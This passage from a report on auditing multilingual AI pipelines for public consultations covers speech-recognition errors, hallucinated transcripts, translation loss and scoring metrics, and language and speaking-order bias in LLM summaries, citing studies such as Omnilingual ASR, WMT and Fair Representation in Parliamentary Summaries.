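Speaker separation often runs alongside word recognition. In *Transsion's Speaker-Attributed Multilingual ASR System for the MLC-SLM 2026 Challenge* (2026), one branch works out who spoke when, another transcribes the words with timestamps, and a last step matches the two. If the timestamps are slightly off, a short "no, not for me" can be assigned to a neighbour. The words then appear in the trace record under the wrong person and perhaps the wrong language. The challenge's training data covers 14 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, and the organisers recorded it in quiet rooms, an easier setting than a hall with eight tables of people talking at once.

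### Error rates in current tests

On read speech, the gap between languages has narrowed a lot. Across 81 languages of FLEURS, the largest model in *Omnilingual ASR* averages a character error rate of 5.6%, compared with 22.6% for Whisper large-v3, although Meta told its own model the language in advance. In a smaller sample covering 58 FLEURS languages, Zolkepli found that Whisper's rate for the typical language was 7.5%, so a group of very poor results must be raising its average.

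Meta's model has an error rate of 10% or less in 78% of the 1,570 languages in its broadest comparison. Of the 546 languages with less than ten hours of transcribed speech for training, only 195 reach that level. The average error rate for these 546 languages is 18%, compared with 3% for languages with more than 50 hours. Luxembourgish does better than most languages with less than ten hours, with an error rate of 6.1% from 8.5 hours.

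These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy on new material, such as a recording of any public meeting, because its training data included other recordings from the same collections as the test recordings. When the researchers left FLEURS out of the training of a smaller model, its error rate on FLEURS rose from 12% to 21%.

People at a meeting also speak without a script. Tu and colleagues collected about 20 hours of mostly conversational YouTube speech per language or regional variety and compared transcription results on it with results on FLEURS, which consists of read speech. The table gives word error rates, including those of one system, Google's Chirp 3, on both kinds of speech.

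| Language | Chirp 3, read speech | Chirp 3, spontaneous speech | Best system, spontaneous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 3.2% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Indonesian | 3.4% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Filipino | 6.6% | 28.2% | 23.7% |
| Malay | 3.9% | 29.0% | 25.2% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 14.2% | 42.7% | 37.1% |

Vietnamese and Malay look nearly equal on the read speech in FLEURS, but in conversation Chirp 3 makes three times as many errors in Malay as in Vietnamese. An organiser who relied on FLEURS would not expect this gap. The videos may explain some of it, since the speakers did not say the same things under the same conditions. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose systems rank at or near the top for several languages. The researchers excluded recordings that were largely unintelligible or full of overlapping speech, so results from a crowded meeting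 could be worse.

In the same benchmark's tests of accented English, the lowest error rates were 7% for Indian English, 11% for Filipino English, 12% for Singaporean English and 24% for Scottish English, so Scottish native speakers fared worse than many people who learned English as a second language. The choice of software can matter more than the accent. On Indian English, Microsoft's Azure had an error rate of 33% and Whisper 8%. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) found no significant overall difference in the UK between people who speak only English and multilingual speakers of English, although two of the three systems it tested did worse for Somali speakers. This doesn't prove that the systems treat all speakers equally, but an auditor should not assume that everyone with a foreign accent loses words.

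### Text that nobody spoke

Speech models sometimes write fluent sentences that are not in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. In the best-known early study, recounted by Zolkepli, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of Whisper transcripts contained entirely invented phrases or sentences. The rate was higher for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of the language disorder aphasia. People also pause when searching for a word in a second language, but this does not show that Whisper invents more text for them.

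Later studies isolated the cause by giving Whisper recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. Zolkepli tested the same version on 42 clips of background noise and got words from 62% of them, a different rate because the two tests used different recordings.

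Rates in ordinary recordings are much lower. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long runs of repeated text and for words where a separate detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 2.94% of clips from spontaneous meetings and 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches. A test on parliamentary speeches would therefore make the problem look negligible for a citizens' assembly.

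Newer repairs change the model's behaviour instead of filtering its output. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's internal signals while it runs. For Whisper large-v3, this reduced the rate of invented text on non-speech recordings from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

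Other developers train the model on recordings of silence and noise, but this can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper wrote words over only 17% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41% of real spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. Missing speech is a worse problem for an audit, because readers can question invented text only if it appears in the transcript, and they may never notice what was left out. Zolkepli then trained Whisper both on silence and on spoken versions of the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words over 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of the phrases. These figures come from Zolkepli's own benchmark, and the retraining helps only organisers who install a repaired version. The original large-v3 still has about 4.6 million downloads a month.

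### SabhaSaar in India's village assemblies

In India, use of these tools is well ahead of published testing. The Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which is responsible for village government, launched SabhaSaar in August 2025 to turn recordings of village assemblies into minutes. By 26 March 2026, about 118,000 village councils and equivalent bodies had used it to produce more than 240,000 sets of minutes, according to government data in ETV Bharat's *SabhaSaar Digital Platform To Be Made More Robust To Help Panchayats* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that the state of Himachal Pradesh then ordered the use of SabhaSaar for the assemblies of 15 August, with a target of 2,603 village councils.

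In Business Standard's *Panchayat Ministry highlights 'Sabhasaar' at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the official Sushil Kumar Lohani describes frequent complaints that minutes did not properly record what people had discussed, and says the new minutes are in the language people speak. SabhaSaar relies on Bhashini, the government's language technology service, and works in 14 Indian languages. India's constitution lists 22, and many villagers speak a local variety that differs from the written standard.

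The government's Press Information Bureau said in 2025 that the tool produces "accurate summaries in real time", and in 2026 the bureau promised "timely and unbiased records". There seems to be no independent published measurement of the tool's accuracy in any of the 14 languages. A village head in Haryana told ETV Bharat that the platform had technical problems and that officials often left his complaints out of their reports, but the article does not explain what went wrong.

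Village council officials may review and edit the draft minutes before approving them, according to a minister's statement in Tech Observer (2026). The published descriptions mention no such role for the villagers who spoke. An official may have little reason to restore a missing complaint about the council, and may not have noticed it at all. An outside auditor would need the recording and the transcript as well as the minutes to tell whether the speech recognition or the summary lost a remark.

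### What to measure

An auditor should have fluent speakers transcribe a sample of recordings in each language, starting from the audio and not from the software's text. Three figures then describe the stage:

- Share of speech time transcribed = minutes of speech with corresponding text / minutes in which a listener hears speech
- Language-identification error = minutes of speech that the software assigns to the wrong language / minutes of speech in the sample
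- Share of claims preserved = claims still intact in the software's transcript / claims in the human transcript

Suppose a Swahili sample contains 80 minutes of speech, and the software produces corresponding text for 72 of them (90%). The human transcript contains 120 claims, and 96 of them (80%) are intact in the software's version. The software missed some claims and garbled others in passages that it did transcribe. A minute should count as transcribed only if the text corresponds to the speech. Otherwise, a minute that the model skipped and filled with invented sentences would count too. Invented claims need a separate count.

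It also helps to record which language the software chose by mistake. A German-speaking reader may still be able to recover the content if the software labels Luxembourgish as German, but if it labels Somali as Arabic, the text is probably useless.

The share of claims preserved is closest to the retention rate of the trace record, but it takes the most work because judges have to read for meaning. Easier measures compare words. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) uses one called word information preserved, in which a missing "not" counts as only one word among many, though it can reverse a claim. The study's manual reference transcript covers nine and a half minutes of one man's speech, which is little evidence of how accurately other people would be transcribed.

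Counting claims also helps in languages without a settled spelling, because a judge can accept a legitimate variant spelling that word error rate would treat as a mistake. But human transcripts need checking too. When Meta commissioned recordings and transcripts for *Omnilingual ASR*, the most common serious faults in the transcripts included text that did not match the audio and text that summarised the speech instead of transcribing it.

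### Repairs, and who can check a transcript

The simplest fix is to ask participants which language they will speak and set the software to that language. Seating people by language, as the facilitators in Esch did for other reasons, makes this easier but does not help a speaker who mixes two languages. Personal microphones, like those at the MIT student assembly, pick up quiet voices and make it much easier to tell who said what, but they cost more than one phone per table and make it harder to speak anonymously.

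Additional training on local recordings can help considerably. For Bambara, versions adapted by the local developers Djelia and RobotsMali did far better than the large multilingual models. Meta's researchers halved the character error rate of their smallest model, from 19.7% to 9.9%, by training it on 8.5 hours of Luxembourgish, though their largest general model still did better than this adapted model without such training. Organisers should use an adapted model only for its own language. Another Malay version of Whisper in Zolkepli's tests matched large-v3 on English, with a word error rate of 3.5%, but its character error rate in the typical FLEURS language was above 100%. Where a language accounts for only a few hours of recordings, paying somebody to transcribe them may be simpler.

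Participants can correct mistakes that nobody else would recognise. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues had speakers correct their own transcripts because they could not find outside annotators who knew both the languages and the scientific vocabulary. Those speakers were fluent in two languages and used to reading technical text. Many residents are not in that position. The fieldwork for *Omnilingual ASR* found that people who speak a less-resourced language perfectly may be uncomfortable with its written form, and somebody who took part through an interpreter may be unable to read the transcript at all. (Members in Esch checked the software's analysis of their discussion, which does not require reading a full transcript but can hide errors in it.)

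Organisers can read the transcript aloud or play the recording alongside it, and let people answer by voice. They should keep the audio until the review is over, since a missing sentence is harder to spot from the transcript alone than a wrong word. They should also note how many people checked their transcripts in each language. If Swahili speakers make few corrections, the transcripts may be good, or hardly anyone may have been able to read them.

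## Translation: meaning that weakens before analysis begins

Even a perfect Swahili transcript is no use to an analyst who reads only English. A person or a model has to translate at some point between the transcript and the English report, and where organisers put that step affects what an auditor can compare later.

### Before, after or inside the analysis

Many organisers translate everything into English before analysing it. *Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (2025), which reports a survey of more than 18,000 people, did this with its open-ended answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translated the answers and sorted them into topics, which two researchers checked and extended. The published dataset has the topics in place of the answers to protect respondents' privacy, so outsiders can't compare any answer with its translation.

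If the organisers keep the originals, translating first is the easiest design to audit. Each statement has one English version that a bilingual reader can compare with the original, and all later stages work in one language. *FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in programming contests, came close to this design. About 17% of its long questionnaire answers contained non-English text. GPT-4o translated what the team needed in English, under instructions not to summarise, rewrite or expand it. Bilingual researchers reviewed the translations, and coders could consult the original for key excerpts. The team then rewrote quoted translations in its own academic English, so those quotations were reworded twice. But when translation comes first, an early error affects every later stage, and analysts who read only English have no reason to suspect it.

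Other organisers analyse the originals and translate only the results, as Dembrane did on request in Esch. Translating twenty headings takes much less work than translating two thousand statements, so organisers can more easily afford a professional translator. But one mistranslated heading misrepresents every statement filed under it. The auditor also needs readers of each language to check all the earlier stages. And somebody has to decide whether a Portuguese group called *controlo humano* ("human control") holds the same view as an English group called "teacher oversight". If they share a view but stay separate, that view looks less popular than it is.

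Giving a multilingual model the mixed-language text and asking for an English summary is the most convenient design, but also the hardest to trace. If the Portuguese-speaking mother's condition is missing from the summary, the auditor can't tell whether the model misread her sentence or understood it and left the condition out. Asking the model afterwards to translate the sentence won't resolve this, because it may do well when translation is its only task. A better check is to replace her sentence with a human translation, run the summary again and see whether the condition appears.

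### Fluent sentences that change a demand

These invented contributions to the consultation on AI in schools and to one on street cameras show how an English translation can read well and still misstate what a participant wants.

| Participant's words and meaning | Fluent translation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *A escola tem de pedir autorização aos pais.* (The school has to ask parents for permission.) | The school should ask parents for permission. | A demand became advice |
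| *Aceito, mas só no secundário.* (I accept it, but only in upper secondary school.) | I accept it. | The condition is missing |
| *On veut plus de caméras.* (We don't want cameras any more.) | We want more cameras. | The position is reversed |
| *Era só o que faltava, uma máquina a dar notas!* (A machine giving marks, that's the last thing we need!) | All that was missing was a machine to give marks. | Sarcasm reads as a wish |
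| *A junta de freguesia nunca nos respondeu.* (The parish council never answered us.) | The authorities never answered us. | The complaint no longer names anyone |

In casual French, people often drop *ne*, the first half of a negation. *On veut plus de caméras* can then mean "we want more cameras" or "we don't want cameras any more", and listeners usually tell the two apart by whether the speaker pronounces the *s* in *plus*. A transcript spells both meanings the same way, so even when every word is correct, the translator may not be able to tell which one the speaker intended.

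Omissions are common enough to matter. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that the company's previous translation model left something out or added something in 21.2% of 5,000 samples from real use. The new version reduced that share by 74%, to roughly 5.5%. Tencent produced these figures itself, using language models as judges, and the samples are not from consultations.

Translation through a third language adds another chance of loss. Organisers may have an interpreter from Turkish into French but none from Turkish into English. Something similar could happen in Esch if the Turkish-speaking member's husband put remarks into French and a facilitator then received them in English. Suppose a Turkish speaker says *Belediye karar vermiş*. The ending *-miş* shows that the speaker has only heard or inferred that the municipality made a decision. A natural French version is *La mairie a décidé*,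 which becomes "The city has decided" in English. The English now states the decision as fact, and nobody working from the French can see the change. If each of two translations preserves 90% of participants' positions and the errors are independent, about 81% survive both. The trace record should therefore name every language used along the way, and judges should compare the English with the Turkish.

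### What translation scores measure

Reference-based scores compare a machine translation with a human one. The oldest ones count shared words or short runs of letters. Suppose the human translation of the mother's sentence is "I don't mind the machine marking the exams, as long as a teacher signs the grade." A machine translation that drops only "don't" contains 15 of its 16 words, while a faithful one, "It's fine by me if a computer grades the exams, provided a teacher approves the mark," contains only five. A simple word count would score the version that reverses her position higher. Newer scores such as COMET22 compare embeddings and handle paraphrase better, but they still require a human translation, which most consultations lack.

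Quality estimation works without a reference translation. A model such as COMETKiwi turns the original and the machine translation into embeddings and predicts how a person would rate the translation, based on many human ratings. It takes little enough computation to run on every statement, but it can fail badly. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) combined COMETKiwi with a similar model, MetricX, to pick the best of up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. Language-detection software flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms over Indonesian. But of the 198 translations selected for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of those selected for Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Most of the flagged documents came from speech.

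COMETKiwi scores are not comparable between languages either. In the same paper, Czech-to-German translations that human judges rated 98.7 out of 100 averaged 0.550 on COMETKiwi, while English-to-Estonian translations rated 88.9 averaged 0.697. That difference is larger than the effect of a serious omission. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that cutting the last quarter off human translations lowered the average score only from 0.55 to 0.45. An organiser could easily produce a table of COMETKiwi averages by language, but would learn little from it about which speakers had lost content.

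General language models make better judges of translation than COMETKiwi22 or xCOMET. *Hy-MT3* reports average agreement with human ratings on data from the 2026 contest of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, COMETKiwi22 scored 0.575, xCOMET scored 0.681, and the best judges built on general models scored about 0.83.

For most languages, WMT's human annotators use Error Span Annotation. They highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and rate the whole passage from 0 to 100. In an older method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, annotators also label the type of each error, and the score is computed from the errors. According to WMT (2025), a major error affects meaning or usability without making the text unusable. Both a reversed position and a wrong date would qualify. The data that WMT released in 2026 contain 561,481 marked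 errors, but Kanojia and colleagues found that the error type field was empty for every one, so the data can't show how often translations lose a negation.

Averages hide such errors further. Suppose one system translates 95 of 100 statements almost perfectly, scoring 95 points on each, but reverses the position in the other five, scoring 40 on each. Its average is 92.25. A second system is slightly clumsy throughout but reverses nothing, and scores 92 on every statement. The first system ranks higher, although it reversed five participants' positions. According to the conference's page on specialised tests (WMT, 2025), seriously misleading translations can get "hidden in the average".

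Average translation quality also depends on whether scores are averaged over passages or documents. The translations that Kanojia and colleagues selected scored 75.8 averaged over passages and 67.4 averaged over documents. The passage average was higher because speech was translated worst and each spoken document counted as only one passage, while a software document could supply up to 37. In a consultation, one participant who contributes many passages that translate well could raise a language's average in the same way.

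### A test of whether the stance survived

Asking bilingual readers what each participant wants avoids most of these problems. The auditor draws a random sample of statements in each language and uses human transcripts if people spoke. One reader labels the originals. Another, who has not seen those labels, labels the English translations. Both record two things:

- Position: for, against, for under conditions, or no clear position
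- Strength: 1 for a remark, 2 for a request, 3 for a demand

Conditional support needs its own label, because otherwise the test would miss the mother's lost condition. The result for each language is a simple share:

Stance preservation = statements with both labels unchanged / statements labelled

Two people may label even the same text differently, so an additional reader should label the originals too. The agreement between the two sets of labels for the originals shows what to expect with no translation at all. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

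| | Portuguese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Statements labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Both labels unchanged | 182 (91%) | 168 (84%) |
| Position changed | 4 | 10 |
| Only strength changed, weaker | 7 | 18 |
| Only strength changed, stronger | 7 | 4 |
| Readers' agreement on the originals | 93% | 93% |

The Portuguese result is close to what the readers' disagreement alone would produce, and as many statements became stronger as weaker. In Swahili, 18 became weaker and four stronger. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in 1,000, so the translations probably soften Swahili demands. Under the rule for the trace record, a changed position or a missing condition counts as a loss at this stage. Strength belongs in a separate column, since a statement can become milder and still make recognisably the same point.

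*Same violence, different answer* (2026) compares how AI systems respond to questions about coercive control in nine languages. It does not study translation, but its labelling method is a useful model. Two AI systems from different developers provisionally coded all the replies, and native speakers then checked about 15% without knowing which system had written a reply or how their colleagues had coded it. On the main outcome, chance-corrected agreement between the two coding systems ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across the languages. An auditor could save work in this way, but would have to check the model's labels separately in every language. The researchers also translated their non-English test material back into the source language. This catches gross errors, but a back-translation may turn an awkward or weakened phrase back into a conventional one and so hide the problem.

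Samples must be large enough to detect rare reversals of meaning. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional linguists marked errors in nine languages, with 25 passages and one annotator per language. If a reader found no reversed positions in 25 statements, the true rate could still be as high as 11%; with 200 statements, the upper limit would be about 1.5%. Measuring agreement between annotators would also require more than one per language.

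Finding even one person who reads the language can be hard. The *Pterodactyl* (2026) team, which built a system that scores translations, had no Northern Sámi speakers. They made test errors by deleting and adding random words, altering punctuation and inserting source text, and acknowledged that this was nowhere near a real development dataset. An audit that relied on such errors would not test for softened demands, which usually still read as normal sentences.

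### Results by language in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 WMT contest, the best system's average human rating for translation from English was 94.5 for Bhojpuri, 91.4 for Japanese, 84.9 for Estonian, 82.1 for Italian and 11.5 for Maasai. Kocmi and colleagues caution against direct comparisons between languages because the systems, annotators and sources differed. The Maasai annotators also agreed poorly with one another. Still, the best Maasai system clearly failed, since it did not exceed 17.5 on any kind of text. Bhojpuri's high rating shows that a language with little training data can still be translated well.

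Speech was the hardest material overall, probably because the systems mostly worked from automatic transcripts. The best Estonian system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. The speech score is more relevant to a consultation with recorded discussions.

Most consultations need translation into English, but none of the language pairs in the 2025 contest goes in that direction. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced new pairs, but these go from English into Armenian, Kazakh, Northern Sámi and other languages. A model that writes Maasai badly might understand it better than it writes it, so an organiser cannot tell from a score of 11.5 how much of a Maasai contribution's meaning would survive translation into English.

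*Hy-MT3* combines both translation directions. It used language models as judges to score many systems on FLORES-200, a collection of parallel test sentences. The figures below are for language pairs that include English.

| System | Main set of 33 languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
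| Hy-MT2, largest version | 92.1 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google | 84.9 | 59.1 |

On this test, the gap between the two groups disappears with the strongest model but is almost 26 points with the small one. An organiser who runs a small model on the city's own computers to protect privacy may therefore treat speakers of smaller languages much worse, while English speakers lose nothing. The averages could hide poor results for individual languages, and clean test sentences are easier than residents' speech.

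Political content can also affect translation quality. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used European Parliament speeches available in 21 languages, or 420 translation directions, and found that quality differed by the speaker's party. A later study, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), offers a possible explanation. Language models assign a probability to any text, and when a basic model assigned low probability to a party's texts, the version trained to follow instructions tended to translate them worse. This pattern was very consistent across languages. These are correlations with general quality scores, so they do not show how often a speaker's position changed. But they suggest that an audit should check unpopular or unusual views separately, since a Swahili speaker with an uncommon opinion could be at a disadvantage because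 of both the language and the opinion.

Evidence from translated survey answers is more limited. The computing survey and the study of programming contests describe how researchers handled the translations, but do not report how many answers changed meaning in each language.

### Interpreters and note-takers

Human interpreters leave things out too. *Fostering Multilingual Deliberation through Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kalampokis, Karacapilidis and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier research in which interpreters pass on only what seems important and necessary. They also tend to "simplify, standardise, and neutralise language", which may reduce conflict. That could help a facilitator, but an auditor would see a neutralised demand as weakened. The paper proposes that machine translation should condense contributions in the same way and adapt to factors such as polarisation among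 participants. Such a tool would merge translation with summary, and might tone down demands when participants disagree most.

The paper gives no omission rate for interpreters, and none seems to have been published for citizens' assemblies. DemNext's *Join the Conversation* describes a European Union citizens' panel with live interpretation in 24 languages, where one observer found the calm English in his headphones miraculous. A listener who depends on the interpretation can't tell what it leaves out. Verhasselt's *Deliberative Democracy Amidst the Tower of Babel* (2025) used surveys and interviews to study two national citizens' assemblies in Luxembourg and found that people could hold meaningful discussions in several languages. The study is good evidence about participation, but it does not measure whether interpretation preserved individual statements.

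The figures are better for written translation, though translators have more time than interpreters. In the 2026 WMT data, Kanojia and colleagues found an average of 0.30 major errors per passage in translations people made from scratch, compared with 0.55 in their own machine-based selection. The human translations ranked first overall, but a year earlier they had reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Automatic scoring can also undervalue human translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) placed those made from scratch only in the middle of its ranking, at an average of 13.3, and put machine translations corrected by people first. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* found that even official translations did not remove the language gap in its summaries.

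Note-takers lose material in every language because people speak faster than almost anyone can type. They have to choose what to write down, and may choose differently when a contribution arrives late through an interpreter. A fair evaluation compares a machine pipeline with whatever the organisers would otherwise use. An auditor can record the interpreter's channel at one session, collect the notes, and apply the same stance test to the recording and the notes.

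Suppose machine translation preserves 84% of the stances that Swahili speakers express, and a live interpreter preserves 78%. Switching to machine translation would help Swahili speakers, but they would still lose 16% of their stances at a stage that English speakers skip.

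## Summarising: whose points are kept

Even when a Swahili speaker's demand is translated accurately, it still has to fit into a much shorter text. Organisers can have a model condense each contribution separately, or give it hundreds of contributions at once and ask for one summary. Some pipelines do both in turn.

When a model condenses contributions one at a time, a judge can compare each output with its single source. In the invented consultation on AI in schools, comparing "Accepts automated marking" with the Portuguese-speaking mother's sentence shows that her condition is missing. This one-to-one comparison is not possible with a summary of 1,000 contributions, because one sentence may represent forty people and an omitted statement has no output of its own to inspect. The auditor has to search the whole summary for the mother's point.

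### Length, frequency and position

A length limit matters even for a single contribution, since a model can cut a condition or a reason and still leave a complete sentence. *GlobeSumm* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to condense passages in 12 languages, then tested how well questions could be answered from the shorter versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the languages. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

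| Condensed version | Average length | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prose summary | 242 | 53.5 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
| Longer prose summary | 579 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 45.6 | 44.7 |
| Separate sentences with key information | 343 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 50.9 | 50.9 |

The separate sentences scored higher than the longer prose summary in all 12 languages, so the format matters as well as the length. Scores rose with length in both English and Arabic, but the Arabic score stayed between 65% and 70% of the English one. Condensing may not explain all of that gap. GPT-3.5 may answer questions less well in Arabic, and the comparison includes no scores for the full passages to check this.

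A summary of many contributions has to leave out whole points, and the obvious way to choose is by how many people made them. This disadvantages concerns concentrated in a small group. For example, a consultation might receive 800 English and 200 Swahili statements, and its summary might have room only for points that at least 30 people made. A concern shared by 40 English speakers (5% of them) would be included. A concern shared by 20 Swahili speakers (10%) and eight English speakers (1%) would have 28 mentions and be left out, even if the model read Swahili perfectly.

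Models can also exaggerate the majority's view. The literature review in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites research in which summaries of opinions amplified the majority's leaning and weakened the minority's. One remedy is to have the model count how often each opinion occurs before it writes the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions, but the results are less consistent with smaller models, which may not count reliably.

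The order of the input can also affect what a summary keeps. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one for, one neutral and one against). The model summarised each set in all six possible orders. Summaries scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on BERTScore, the embedding-based similarity measure, against an article when it came first than when it came second or third. This effect is small, and measures of shared wording and factual support showed no significant effect.

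When the input is long, summaries often represent the middle worst. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that untrained models took less evidence from the middle, although the reference summaries in most of its datasets drew evenly on the whole text. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries were also less faithful to documents in the middle of the input.

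If a summary depends on the order of the contributions, sorting the organisers' file by language can make it favour some languages over others. Ma recounts an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) in which sorting tweets by dialect led the summaries to favour whichever group came first. A consultation website could easily export all the English answers, then the French, then the Swahili. Shuffling the file before summarising takes almost no effort, and an auditor can rerun the summary with several different shuffles to see how much the result depends on the order.

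### Inclusion bias, misrepresentation and coverage parity

Summaries can treat groups unequally in two ways, which need separate measures. Inclusion bias occurs when summaries leave out one group's points more often than another's. Misrepresentation is unequal when summaries more often credit one group with things its members did not say. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, defined both biases for people mentioned in news articles and called the second "hallucination bias". A summary that never mentions conditions on automated marking leaves out part of what the mother said, while one that reports her as opposed to automated marking misrepresents her.

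To measure inclusion, Li and colleagues start from their estimates of how likely each source document is to support each fact in a summary. A group's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all the facts and all the group's documents. In a consultation, the groups would be languages. If c is the coverage averaged over all statements and c₁ to c_K are the values for K languages, then

Equal Coverage = (|c₁ − c| + … + |c_K − c|) / K

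A higher Equal Coverage value means less equal treatment, despite the name. Suppose a consultation has equal numbers of English and Swahili statements, and coverage is 0.30 for English and 0.20 for Swahili. The overall average is 0.25 and each language differs from it by 0.05, so the Equal Coverage value is 0.05.

Coverage Parity measures how far each statement's coverage is above or below the average for its summary, averages these differences by language, and then averages the absolute values of the results. Chance differences between summaries can therefore cancel out. A system that favours English by the same margin in each of ten such consultations has a Coverage Parity value of 0.05, while one that favours English in five and Swahili in the other five scores 0. Their Equal Coverage values are identical, but only the first system has a persistent bias. The sign of a language's average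 shows whether the summaries favour it.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier and found that most favoured particular political leanings, stances or sentiments. On political tweets, however, sentences picked at random had an Equal Coverage value of 0.028, which is lower and therefore better than any model's (0.043 to 0.048). Random sentences rarely make a useful summary, and a low value can mean that a summary covers very little. If coverage were 0.02 for English and 0.01 for Swahili, the value would be 0.005, even though Swahili statements had half the coverage. An audit should therefore also report the ratio of coverage between languages.

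### Scoring a debate speaker by speaker

The most detailed study of language and summaries is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, by Cunningham, Cross and Greene of University College Dublin. They sampled 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups, across 50 debates in the European Parliament. The debates date from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts.

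Five models summarised every debate in English: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each used four methods:

- Single step: the model reads the whole debate and writes the summary.
- Single step with an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary".
- One intermediate stage: the model first condenses each speech into a headline, issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations, and then combines these.
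- Two intermediate stages: after condensing the speeches, the model summarises all the issues together, then all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals, and finally combines the four results.

Fifty debates, five models, four methods and two transcripts (the multilingual original and the official English translation) make 2,000 summaries.

Scoring whole summaries would have missed many of the omissions. In the paper's toy debate about doughnuts, a summary that leaves out Ringo, who prefers pastries, gets a BERTScore of 0.71, while a legitimate paraphrase of all three speakers gets 0.62. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, is even more misleading, giving 0.69 to the summary without Ringo and 0.07 to the paraphrase. The summary without Ringo scores higher because most of its text still matches, and neither metric measures whose words are missing.

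The researchers therefore scored each speech separately, against what another model, Alibaba's Qwen3, could reconstruct of it from the summary, and averaged the results:

Fidelity = (score of speech 1 + … + score of speech n) / n

The model cannot reconstruct Ringo's view from the summary, so he scores zero. If John and Paul each score about 0.77, the average for the three is 0.51. The summary that omits Ringo's view now correctly ranks below the paraphrase, which scores 0.56, but the gap is small.

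BERTScore has two components, recall and precision. Recall measures how much of the original speech reappears in the reconstruction, and low recall for one group indicates inclusion bias. Precision measures how well the original speech supports the reconstruction, and low precision indicates misrepresentation. The distinction is less clear when a summary drops a condition. "Accepts automated marking" contains only what the mother said, so it could score well on precision even though it misstates her position.

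The reconstruction itself could introduce errors, so the researchers had four models reconstruct 147 speeches and compared the scores. These correlated at between 0.74 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the choice of model made only a moderate difference. In the human check of 30 speakers, accuracy was 96%, or 97.5% when the majority of annotators decided. Neither check tests how well the similarity score compares texts in different languages.

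### What speaking order did, and what staged summaries changed

Speaking order had a stronger effect than language. The researchers fitted a curve to the fidelity scores, with x running from 0 at the start of a debate to 1 at the end. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the single-step method, the curve is

ln(fidelity / (1 − fidelity)) = −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x²

This gives a fidelity of 0.46 at the start of a debate and 0.17 in the middle, where x is 0.5. The table shows the same calculation, from the published coefficients, for all five models. The values are similarity scores, so 0.46 does not mean that 46% of a speech survived.

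| Model | Single step: start | Middle | End | Two intermediate stages: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

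The Claude models favoured early speakers and the two small models favoured late ones, often ignoring speakers in the middle. GPT-5 had only a mild preference for early speakers. Asking the models to give speakers equal attention did not significantly change any model's order bias. GPT-5's summaries were less faithful overall with this instruction, so it may have done some harm.

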